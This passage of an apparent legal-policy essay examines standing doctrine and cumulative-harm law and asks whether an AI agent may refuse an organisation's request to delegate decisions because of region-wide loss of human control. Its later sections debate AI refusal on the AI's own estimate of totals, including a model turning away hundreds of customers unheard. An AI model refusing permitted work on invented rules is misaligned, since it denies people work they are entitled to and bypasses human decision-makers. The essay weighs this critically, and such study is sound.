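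A legislature could write a similar two-step rule for delegation. A court would first ask whether, with all the delegations taken together, people in the region could still get a bad decision corrected. If not, it would ask who had contributed significantly. The 701st organisation's share is tiny, so a court that judged organisations one by one would spare it. Under *Delimitis*, however, a court considers all of a supplier's contracts together, so the company that sold agents to 400 of the organisations would be a major contributor. Its agent would have a legal reason to refuse a new customer, while an agent from a supplier with ten customers could accept the same work. Like designation, the rule could miss a region served only by small suppliers, and competition between them would not preserve human control.

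*Neste* suggests treating a delegation more leniently if the organisation can reverse it. An organisation that keeps practised staff and can take its decisions back within a month does less lasting damage than one that dismisses them all. But a right to cancel the software on 30 days' notice would make little difference if the organisation needed two years to train new staff. As with the ice-cream contracts, a court should look at how long the arrangement would last in practice.

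Article 101 itself could apply to part of the 701st request. If the organisation asked an agent to sign a ten-year exclusive contract with a large AI supplier, and similar contracts already tied most of the region, the exclusivity clause might be void. The agent could decline that clause, sign a short-term contract without it and take over every decision the same day. Competition law would not protect the employees whom the agent replaces, because it protects rival suppliers' chance to win the organisation's business.

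## Who may sue over a harm that everyone shares

Courts generally expect people who sue to have a dispute of their own, a requirement American lawyers call standing. Delimitis got a court to examine his beer contract because the brewery had kept DM 6,032 of his money. A drinker who only thought that Germany had too many tied pubs would have found it much harder to get a hearing. The requirement can make it hard to sue over cumulative harms, because a loss spread over everybody may give nobody a dispute of their own.

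### What a plaintiff has to show

Article III of the US Constitution confines federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) sets out three things that a plaintiff must show as a result:

1. **Injury.** The plaintiff has suffered a concrete and personal harm, or is about to.
2. **Causation.** The harm can be traced to the defendant, and does not come from the independent choices of someone outside the case.
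3. **Redress.** A favourable ruling would probably put the harm right.

Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, wanted US agencies to consult wildlife officials before funding projects abroad. Two of its members had visited project areas in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to go back to see crocodiles, elephants and leopards. One of them admitted she had no date in mind, because Sri Lanka was in a civil war. The Court held that such "some day" intentions did not show an imminent injury.

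Four justices also doubted that a ruling would help. The US aid agency had paid less than 10 per cent of the cost of the Sri Lankan project, and nothing showed that the project would stop, or harm fewer animals, without that money. The Maryland judges were far less demanding when they stopped Schaefer's slaughterhouse from discharging blood into the stream, even though they accepted that the stream would stay almost as foul.

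### Complaints that belong to every citizen

In *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), a taxpayer objected to federal grants meant to reduce deaths among mothers and babies, arguing that Congress had no power to make the grants and that they would raise her taxes. The Court refused to rule on her claim, reasoning that if she could sue, every other taxpayer could do the same over every other spending law. If 10 million taxpayers equally shared the cost of a $10 million programme, each would lose $1, which the Court would not treat as a private injury. Although the Court counted Filburn's wheat together with everyone else's to uphold a regulation in *Wickard*, it would not add up taxpayers' losses in *Frothingham* to let one of them sue.

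In *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* (1974), the Supreme Court extended this reasoning to citizens. The Constitution bars anyone "holding any Office under the United States" from sitting in Congress, yet 130 members belonged to the military reserves when opponents of the Vietnam War sued. The trial judge agreed with the opponents that a reserve commission was such an office, but the Supreme Court reversed without deciding that point. The justices considered the injury abstract because every citizen has the same interest in an independent Congress. Lawyers call such a complaint a generalised grievance.

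The trial judge had been influenced by the thought that if these plaintiffs could not sue, in practice nobody could. Chief Justice Warren Burger replied that this was no reason to find standing. In a case about secret CIA spending decided the same day, the Court went further and treated the lack of any possible plaintiff as a sign that the Constitution leaves the subject to Congress and the voters.

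### Why judges turn these cases away

The main reason for limiting who may sue is the separation of powers. In *Lujan*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that protecting the public's interest in lawful government is a job for Congress and the President. If any citizen could sue over any breach, judges would supervise the whole executive branch. Judges also make better decisions when they can see how a rule affected a particular person. And the people most affected by an act may prefer not to challenge it, but a stranger's lawsuit would take that choice from them.

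The Supreme Court unanimously restated these reasons in 2024, in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had sued the Food and Drug Administration for making the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain, though they neither prescribed nor used it. Some of the doctors argued that they would have to treat more patients with complications. Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked in reply whether a paediatrician could challenge a new school football league because it would bring in more injured children. The associations pointed to the money they had spent opposing the changes, but the Court answered that a group cannot "spend its way into standing", according to the National Law Review's *SCOTUS Update*. The Court again rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue.

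An obvious objection is that this protects the most widespread harms from any challenge. The Court accepted that objection in a 1973 case about railway freight rates and the environment, a year before *Schlesinger*. It said people who were actually injured could have standing even if many others were injured too, because otherwise the most damaging government acts could be "questioned by nobody".

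Courts can fairly send people to politics instead when the harm is large enough for voters to notice. This answer is weaker when each person loses a dollar, because few people will organise a campaign over so little. Gradual disempowerment would weaken it further, since Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence as voters, among other things. That objection has little force yet in the region with 700 delegations, because residents can still elect a legislature that would limit those delegations.

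### Widely shared but concrete

The Supreme Court reconciled most of these rulings in *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998) by separating abstract harms from harms that are merely widely shared. Voters had asked the Federal Election Commission to treat AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, as a political committee, which would have required it to publish its donors and spending. The Commission refused, and the voters sued. The majority held that they had a real injury because they lacked information that would help them judge candidates and that, on their reading of the statute, AIPAC had to disclose. Millions of other voters lacked it too, but the majority compared them to the victims of a mass accident, who can sue no matter how many others were hurt.

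Scalia argued in dissent that each victim of an accident has his own burns, whereas the missing list of donors affected every voter in exactly the same way. He was right that these harms differ, but under his approach no voter could have enforced the disclosure law in court.

Loss of human control could fall on either side of this line. If an AI agent wrongly refuses a woman's benefits claim and she can find no one able to correct it, she has lost money. Her neighbour, who has made no claim but dislikes living where few people can overrule an agent, has a complaint much like the one in *Schlesinger*.

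### States and small contributions

In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court (2007) let a state sue the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, even though climate change harms everyone. Massachusetts owned much of its coastline, which the rising sea was already eroding, so it had suffered a concrete loss. The agency argued that American cars contributed too little to matter, especially with emissions growing in China and India. The majority answered that US transport produced more than 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, and that a cut would slow global warming even if it could not reverse it.

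A share of just over 6 per cent was therefore enough in 2007, whereas four justices in *Lujan* had counted the aid agency's small share of the funding against the plaintiffs. Part of the explanation is how the harm responds to a cut. Let *H*(*n*) be the total harm from *n* equal contributions. Stopping one of them repairs

*H*(*n*) − *H*(*n* − 1).

Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to warming, so a single emitter makes a small difference. A single backer of a dam may make no difference, because the dam might go ahead without them.

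The other part is that Massachusetts was a state. The majority gave it "special solicitude", relying partly on a 1907 case in which Georgia sued over polluted air from a copper works across its border. Congress had also given Massachusetts a right to challenge the agency's refusal, which relaxed the test for redress. Private plaintiffs have had less success. In *Washington Environmental Council v. Bellon* (2013), a federal appeals court held that conservation groups could not sue over five oil refineries that produced about 6 per cent of Washington state's greenhouse gases, because the link to any local harm was too weak.

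Four justices dissented in *Massachusetts*, and the Court has since been less willing to let states sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants, and three justices suggested that lower courts stop relying on special solicitude. State attorneys general can still bring public nuisance claims under their own law, as many did over opioids.

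### Rights that Congress creates

Congress can help by giving people new rights, but only within limits. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action* records that the company sent only 1,853 of the misleading reports to anyone else. The other 6,332 could not recover damages for the false label in their files, even though a statute gave them a right to sue. Five justices held that breaching the statute was not in itself an injury.

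Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims* describes the dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas, who would have asked whether Congress had created a right for particular people or for the public at large. Under his test, a person with a right of their own could sue whenever someone violated it. This test would be easier to apply than the majority's, which requires judges to decide whether a new harm resembles one courts have traditionally recognised.

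*Akins* still applied after *TransUnion*. A year later, the D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, let voters sue over undisclosed spending that they said a political group had coordinated with Hillary Clinton's campaign. The court called their lack of information a "quintessential informational injury".

Two more recent rulings favoured plaintiffs who lose sales or stand for office over people who share a harm with everyone else. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge federal approval of California's car-emission rules because they would probably sell more fuel without the rules. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (January 2026), it let a congressman challenge the counting of postal ballots that arrive after election day, without having to prove that those ballots might cost him the election. The majority thought a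 candidate's stake in a fair count was different from a voter's. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that every voter has the same interest.

### Europe: clementines and older women

The EU's Court of Justice is at least as strict when private parties challenge EU measures directly. In *Plaumann* (1963), a German importer of clementines challenged the European Commission's refusal to let Germany lower the import duty on them. The Court held that he could sue only if the decision affected him because of something that set him apart from everyone else, and that importing clementines did not set him apart because anyone could do it.

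Under this test, the more people a measure harms, the fewer can challenge it. In 2021 the Court used it to turn away families from several countries who argued that the EU's climate target for 2030 was too weak. Each family suffered in its own way from heat or drought, but so did many other people. The Court usually defends the test by saying that people can sue in a national court, which can then refer the question to it. The Dutch nitrogen case and *Delimitis* both reached the Court this way. However, this route does not help someone who has no national measure to challenge.

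The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, found another solution in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which makes dangerous heatwaves more frequent. The judges rejected the four women's own complaints. To sue over climate change, an individual must face an especially intense risk and have a pressing need for personal protection, and the women had not shown either.

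The association could sue because it was lawfully established, existed to protect people from climate change, and was able to represent those affected. It did not have to prove that any member could have sued alone. The Court held, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, and rejected the argument that the country's small share of world emissions excused it.

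Letting an association sue when its members could not gives a shared harm one organised plaintiff without opening the courts to every resident. The result looks odd, because an association cannot suffer from heat. An American federal court would have dismissed the case, because an association there can sue on its members' behalf only if at least one of them could have sued individually.

### When there is no ruling to predict

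These limits are a problem for an AI agent that decides what is lawful by predicting how courts will rule. Suppose such an agent had managed the Pentagon's reserve rolls in 1975, and an official had asked it to give a senator a commission. After *Schlesinger*, the agent could have confidently predicted that a judge would dismiss any citizen's lawsuit. But the Constitution still bound the Pentagon, and the Supreme Court had never said that the commissions were lawful.

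O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this problem. They note that many rules binding the executive branch are, in the legal scholar Trevor Morrison's words, "unlikely ever to come before a court in justiciable form", so prediction is hard to use for them. The gap is therefore widest in government, where they most want AI agents to follow the law.

An agent has to distinguish the probability that its action breaches the law from the probability that it would lose in court. Suppose it sees a 90 per cent chance that a court would find a breach if the court decided the merits, but only a 2 per cent chance that anybody could bring the case. Its chance of losing in court is then 0.9 × 0.02, or 1.8 per cent. An "AI henchman" would act on the 1.8 per cent, but a law-following AI should act on the 90 per cent, for the same reason that it may not count on hiding the evidence.

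It could do this by predicting what a court would decide if someone were able to sue, but there may be few precedents to base the prediction on. In *Schlesinger*, the Court observed that federal courts had never interpreted the constitutional provision at issue. Without precedents, the agent would have to rely on its own reading of the text, which O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to avoid because it might be eccentric. Formal opinions from the Justice Department can fill some of the gap, although they come from the branch whose powers are in dispute. In a doubtful case, an agent that asked its principal for a written legal opinion before acting would be deciding less on its own than one that simply refused.

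### Who could challenge the 701st request?

Several people in the region might consider suing the 701st organisation in a US federal court.

| Possible plaintiff | Loss | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant whom the agent wrongly refuses | A job, loan or benefit | Yes, to challenge that refusal |
| Resident who may apply some day | Nothing yet | No |
| Reviewer dismissed because of the agent | Her wages | Probably |
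| Resident worried about the loss of human control | The same as every other resident | No |
| State attorney general | The welfare of the state's residents | Possibly |

The dismissed reviewer is best placed to challenge the delegation itself, because she lost her job to it and a court could order the organisation to reinstate her. If the benefits office belongs to a city, local taxpayers might also qualify, because *Frothingham* did not bar them from challenging illegal city spending. State courts set their own rules on who may sue. North Carolina's Supreme Court held in 2021 that the state constitution does not require the kind of injury that federal courts demand, so the legislature there can let people sue over the breach of a statutory right alone.

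Even with standing, these people would have to show which law the organisation had broken by delegating, and in the hypothetical region it had broken none. An agent that honestly predicted the result would therefore expect the organisation to win even if every resident could sue. The lack of a plaintiff is not evidence of a breach, though it may hide one, as perhaps it did with the reserve commissions.

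A legislature could create both a rule and plaintiffs able to enforce it by giving everyone whom an agent turns down a right to have a trained person reconsider the decision within 30 days. EU data protection law already gives many people a similar right after a fully automated decision. An applicant who lost a loan because nobody was available to reconsider the refusal would have a concrete injury even under *TransUnion*. An agent asked to replace an organisation's last reviewers could then predict how a court would actually rule, and decline until the organisation kept someone to hear appeals. But the lawsuit would concern only one applicant and one missing reviewer, so the judge would have no reason to count the other 700 delegations.

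## What the ten cases share, and what they would let an AI do

The table compares the ten cases on the five questions. Environmental review has two rows because the US statute and the EU directive impose very different duties.

| Case | Who adds up? | What is counted? | Where does the threshold lie? | Who bears the duty? | What must one contributor do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US commerce power | Congress | Effects of similar acts on interstate trade | A rational basis for finding a substantial effect | Nobody, until Congress legislates | Nothing without a statute |
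| US environmental review | Federal agency | Effects of a project and, to a shrinking extent, of others | A significant effect | The agency | Wait for the study |
| EU Habitats Directive | National authority | Harm to one site from all projects | Any reasonable scientific doubt | The authority, then the applicant | Show there is no harm, or stop |
| New Jersey permits | State department | Stressors in a neighbourhood | Lower of the state and county medians | Applicant for a listed plant | If new, add to no adverse stressor |
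| Nuisance | Court, once somebody sues | Contributions to one interference | Unreasonable interference | Each polluter sued | Stop, or pay a share |
| Opioids | Distributor for its own sales, DEA for all | Pills each pharmacy orders | Unusual size, frequency or pattern | Distributor | Report the order; hold it until cleared |
| Systemic firms | Council of regulators | Harm one firm's distress could do | A threat to financial stability | The named firm | Hold more capital and carry on |
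| Mortgage limits | Bank of England committee | Large loans as a share of new ones | 15% | Lender | Under the 2014 rule, refuse or shrink the loan |
| EU platforms and AI models | The company, with the Commission checking | Risks across all users | No fixed level of harm | Large platforms and model providers | Nothing, if only a user |
| Beer ties | Court | Similar contracts in a market | A closed market and a significant share | Supplier | Do without the void clause |
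| Standing | Nobody | One plaintiff's own loss | A concrete, personal injury | Plaintiff, who must prove it | Nothing |

### Where the doctrines agree and differ

In most of these cases, a legislature, agency or court adds up the effects. Companies do it under the EU's platform and AI laws, and opioid distributors did it for their own sales, but an authority can check their work.

Most of the duties begin at a threshold that officials can measure. Officials had often recorded the figures, such as wheat acreage, nitrogen deposits, truck traffic and household debt, for years before anyone used them to refuse something. The river cases are the main exception, because a judge needed only witnesses who could smell the stream. Officials have no such figures for delegation, and witnesses can't directly perceive that a region is losing its last capable reviewers.

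The heavier duties tend to fall on large actors. Regulators supervise lenders rather than borrowers, and the Commission fines the platform rather than the person who posted a video. A few large firms are easier to supervise than millions of customers, and they can see more of the total. The 701st organisation is in the customer's position, so lawmakers following this pattern would look first at the companies that supply the agents.

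Only a few of the doctrines can make a single act unlawful because of what other people have done. The Habitats Directive and New Jersey's law do this through permits, the 2014 mortgage rule did it through a quota, and nuisance and competition law do it through a judge's ruling after the act. In each case, lawmakers or judges had already decided what they wanted to protect, such as a bog or a competitive beer market, but they have not yet done so for human decision-making.

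The doctrines differ on whether a contributor has to know about the cumulative effect. Knowledge can turn a reasonable discharge into a nuisance, but a beer tie can be void even if neither party knew of the other ties. When an AI agent refuses a task, the organisation goes without a service but isn't punished, which is more like losing a contract clause than paying damages. A legislature could therefore require refusals whatever the organisation knew.

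Reversibility matters most in competition law, where petrol stations' contracts were upheld because either side could end them on a year's notice. Dutch judges gave it little weight when they struck down an exemption for construction emissions even though the work was temporary.

Proof of contribution matters most to the 701st organisation. The Maryland court stopped a slaughterhouse even though the blood it discharged was barely detectable, while the European Commission normally disregards a brewery with less than 5 per cent of the market. The Habitats Directive reverses the burden of proof, so doubt about a project's effects is a reason to refuse it. An organisation with one delegation in 701 would almost always win if somebody else had to prove that its share was significant, but would usually lose if it had to prove that its share was harmless.

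### What a model's provider can see

These doctrines developed for contributors who knew little about one another, but one company's AI model may receive thousands of the requests. Suppose a single model runs 420 of the 700 agents in the region. Each customer sees only its own delegation, but the provider could count all 420. If the provider knows it has 60 per cent of the market, it can estimate the total as 420 divided by 0.6, or 700. The estimate depends on an accurate market share. If the provider mistakenly put its share at 50 per cent, it would estimate 840 delegations.

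Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, show that a provider can count subtle patterns across its users while keeping their conversations private. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger model rated the rest for three risks: that Claude might distort the user's picture of reality, make moral judgements in the user's place, or take over decisions that depended on the user's own values. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, although that is a loose test on a four-level scale.

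Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average, so a provider that trains its model to please users has little incentive to reduce them.

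The study is good evidence that a provider could keep a count, but it did not produce the count needed for the 701st request. It assessed each conversation separately and tallied the worrying ones, whereas the region's problem comes from requests that are individually fine. Its definition of losing power also leaves out most loss of skill. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but owns a GPS device has not lost power in this sense, and the same may be true of a retired loan officer. The data covered consumers, not organisations, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To track delegation over several years, a provider would have to record whether each customer was handing over a decision and whether anyone could still reverse it.

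Residents who apply to the 701st organisation are bystanders, because the agent works for somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used simulations to study what happens to bystanders. On a five-by-five grid, a simulated user and a simulated bystander each tried to reach a series of goals, while an AI assistant moved boxes to help the user. The researchers measured each one's "empowerment", meaning how far its own actions determined what happened next. The bystander's loss was

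*D* = *J*(random assistant) − *J*(trained assistant),

where *J* is the bystander's total empowerment over a run. A positive *D* means that the bystander had less influence than it would have had beside an assistant that acted at random.

They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability, and trained the assistant in two ways. The most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, produced both the highest and the lowest rates of harm. The bystander lost empowerment in 96 per cent of layouts when this assistant worked out the user's goal and pursued it, and in 27 per cent when it tried to keep the user's options open. In some layouts where the bystander began trapped in a corner, the assistant left it there because freeing it did nothing for the user.

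Yang and colleagues also proved that small losses can accumulate. Let *η* measure how much more often the trained assistant helps the user at the bystander's expense than the random one does, *δ* the smallest loss each such action causes the bystander, and *ε* the most the bystander can gain from everything else. The bystander is worse off whenever *ηδ* > *ε*.

An assistant trained to help both the user and the bystander raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had harmed the bystander. It made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. These percentages can't be applied to a benefits office, because the people were simulated and the comparison was with random behaviour, not with having no assistant. Each layout had only one assistant, so the experiments do not test what 701 of them would do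 together. They do show that an assistant can serve its user faithfully and, with no ill intent, leave someone else with less control.

### Rules that developers write for their own models

Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should behave. Because Claude usually cannot verify who is asking, the January 2026 version suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response overall. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage with it.

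This test is about bad actors hidden among good ones, but all 701 organisations are good. Someone could extend it by asking what would happen if Claude accepted every such request. In the earlier example, each delegation saved one organisation $10,000 and cost the region $50,000. Each organisation benefits when Claude accepts, but accepting every request causes a net loss of $40,000 per delegation. The $50,000 was invented, though, and a model would have to guess the real figure.

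In the constitution, Anthropic also tells Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. It reasons that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and employees, who could refuse, and that Claude should be able to refuse too. Kulveit and colleagues also value the check that human refusal puts on power. But Anthropic judges legitimacy by whether the process is fair, accountable and open, and the 701st organisation is signing an ordinary contract that gives it no unusual power.

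OpenAI leans further towards leaving such choices to people. It reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the document's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose", which seems to weigh against refusing the 701st request in the name of human agency. The model is still allowed to raise overlooked consequences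 and help the user reflect. On that approach, an agent could tell the 701st organisation about the other 700 and then do the work.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects a future in which a few people control AI. The same post describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, relies partly on competition to prevent a concentration of power, but competition among suppliers would not preserve anyone's ability to overrule an agent.

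All of this is company policy, which companies can change. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's October revision lets users override the principle on controlling side effects, which they previously could not do. Lost human skill is a side effect of delegation, so that change could matter here. Forethought's *What should go in a model spec?* likewise treats whether a model should report wrongdoing to help prevent extreme concentrations of power as a company's choice. An agent that refuses on these grounds should therefore tell its principal that its developer does not allow the work, because it would be false to claim that the law forbids it.

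### Three rules an agent could obey

A legislature could give a law-following AI a rule about the total in at least three ways. Each would need a different measure of human control.

The law could set a published cap on the share of applications that agents decide alone, much as the 2014 mortgage rule limited large loans. Regulators would measure the share of decisions in which a person could really have reached a different result, which signatures would not prove. Inspectors could plant known mistakes among the agent's recommendations and count how many the staff caught. If staff review a fraction *r* of decisions and catch a fraction *d* of the planted mistakes, the effective human share is *rd*. An office that reviews 30 per cent of decisions and catches one mistake in ten has an effective share of 3 per cent, while one that reviews 10 per cent and catches eight in ten has 8 per cent.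 A simple count of reviews would rank the second office lower.

**A permit with a baseline.** An authority could refuse any delegation that would take the region's reserve capacity below a fixed level. Reserve capacity is the number of applications that people could decide properly in a day if the agents stopped. The authority could estimate it through drills in a sample of organisations, though answers would be slower on those days. Suppose people could decide 4,000 applications a day when the law passed, and the law set the baseline at a quarter of that, 1,000. Drills now put capacity at 1,020, and the 701st organisation plans to dismiss staff who can decide 30 a day. That would leave 990, so the authority would refuse unless the organisation kept enough staff to decide ten a day. But a drill could easily be wrong by 100 applications, so the law would have to specify whether the authority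 should approve or refuse a delegation when it can't tell whether capacity would fall below the baseline.

**A duty on providers.** The law could require each provider to report how many decisions its models make that no person can reverse, by region and type, and to hold new requests once an authority announces that a region has reached its limit. No provider could calculate the regional total alone, so the authority would have to combine their reports, as a clearinghouse now does for opioid distributors. Providers would also make mistakes in recognising delegations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests in a month would hand over a whole class of decisions, and a provider's software catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900. The software would flag 293 requests, and 198 of them, about two-thirds, would be false alarms. The law should therefore require the provider to ask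 the customer before refusing a request.

The reporting part of the provider duty would be a sensible place to start, because it would produce some of the figures that the other two rules need. It might also show that the region still has plenty of capable people and needs no limit.

### Objections to refusing because of the total

Until a legislature passes such a rule, an agent could refuse only on its own estimate of the total, which would make it an unelected regulator. A model might refuse 420 organisations on the same morning, without giving any of them a hearing or an appeal, while a loan officer who turns down a job on principle affects one lender. Defenders of refusal can reply that private parties such as breweries already make judgements about totals. This comparison supports refusal only when the agent applies an existing legal test rather than one it invented, because a brewery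 predicts how a court would apply such a test, and the court can correct it.

A model's own judgement might not favour human control. Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, asked several models about AI strategy and found that their answers generally accepted people ceding decisions to AI if the gains in welfare were large enough. The test was exploratory and designed to cost less than $20 to run, so it is weak evidence about any particular model. Still, there is little reason to assume that AI agents will defend human control unprompted.

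A refusal based on the total is also unfair to whoever asks last. The 701st organisation did no more than the first, and its rivals keep their savings. Good legislation can fix much of this with permits that expire or limits that apply to old and new delegations alike. It could also let organisations trade their places. If an agent saves the 12th organisation $4,000 a year and would save the 701st $10,000, both gain when the 12th sells its place for $7,000 a year. But a lender could outbid a benefits office whose claimants need quick answers more. An agent acting alone cannot arrange any of this, because it can turn away only the organisation that is asking.

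The refused organisation may use another model. Nineteenth-century judges would not have accepted that as a defence, since they stopped one polluter even when others carried on. But it is a serious practical problem, because a refusal that only changes the supplier preserves no human skill and delays applicants. If customers like being relieved of decisions, as the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest some users do, providers that refuse will lose business to those that do not. A law binding every provider would reduce this problem, but it could miss an organisation that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers. A cap or permit requirement on the organisation would apply whichever model it used. Reid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents that interact in open environments, where the controls increasingly lie in shared frameworks and public infrastructure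 that no single organisation runs.

Another worry is that agents would enforce vague law too perfectly. Words such as "unreasonable" and "significant" are tolerable partly because people apply them unevenly and courts gradually settle what they mean. Suppose a model refuses whenever it sees at least a 50 per cent chance of a breach. If its estimate rose from 49 to 51 per cent, it would switch from accepting every organisation in the region to refusing them all. Its refusals might also prevent the disputed act, so that no court would hear a case that could show the model was wrong. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, fears that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle as AI agents take on legal roles. This objection is convincing for vague standards but much weaker for a numerical cap, which leaves little to interpret. When a standard is vague, an agent could warn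 its principal and ask for a lawyer's opinion, and refuse only when a breach is clear.

The last objection is that AI may increasingly shape the laws it is supposed to obey. Kolt observes that AI agents can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like a judge's, and he expects them to influence the rules that govern them. If legislators relied on an agent to draft the cap on delegation, choose the measure and estimate the threshold, compliance with that cap would be poor evidence that people were still in control. Kolt hopes humans and AI can reshape the law together in a way that preserves human agency, but that requires people who can understand a proposal and reject it.

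A legislature could make this easier by choosing measures that residents can check without an AI, such as the number of trained reviewers or the results of a public drill. The limit should also cover the authority that enforces it. Otherwise the authority could hand its own monitoring to AI agents and become one more office in the region where nobody could tell whether the figures were right.
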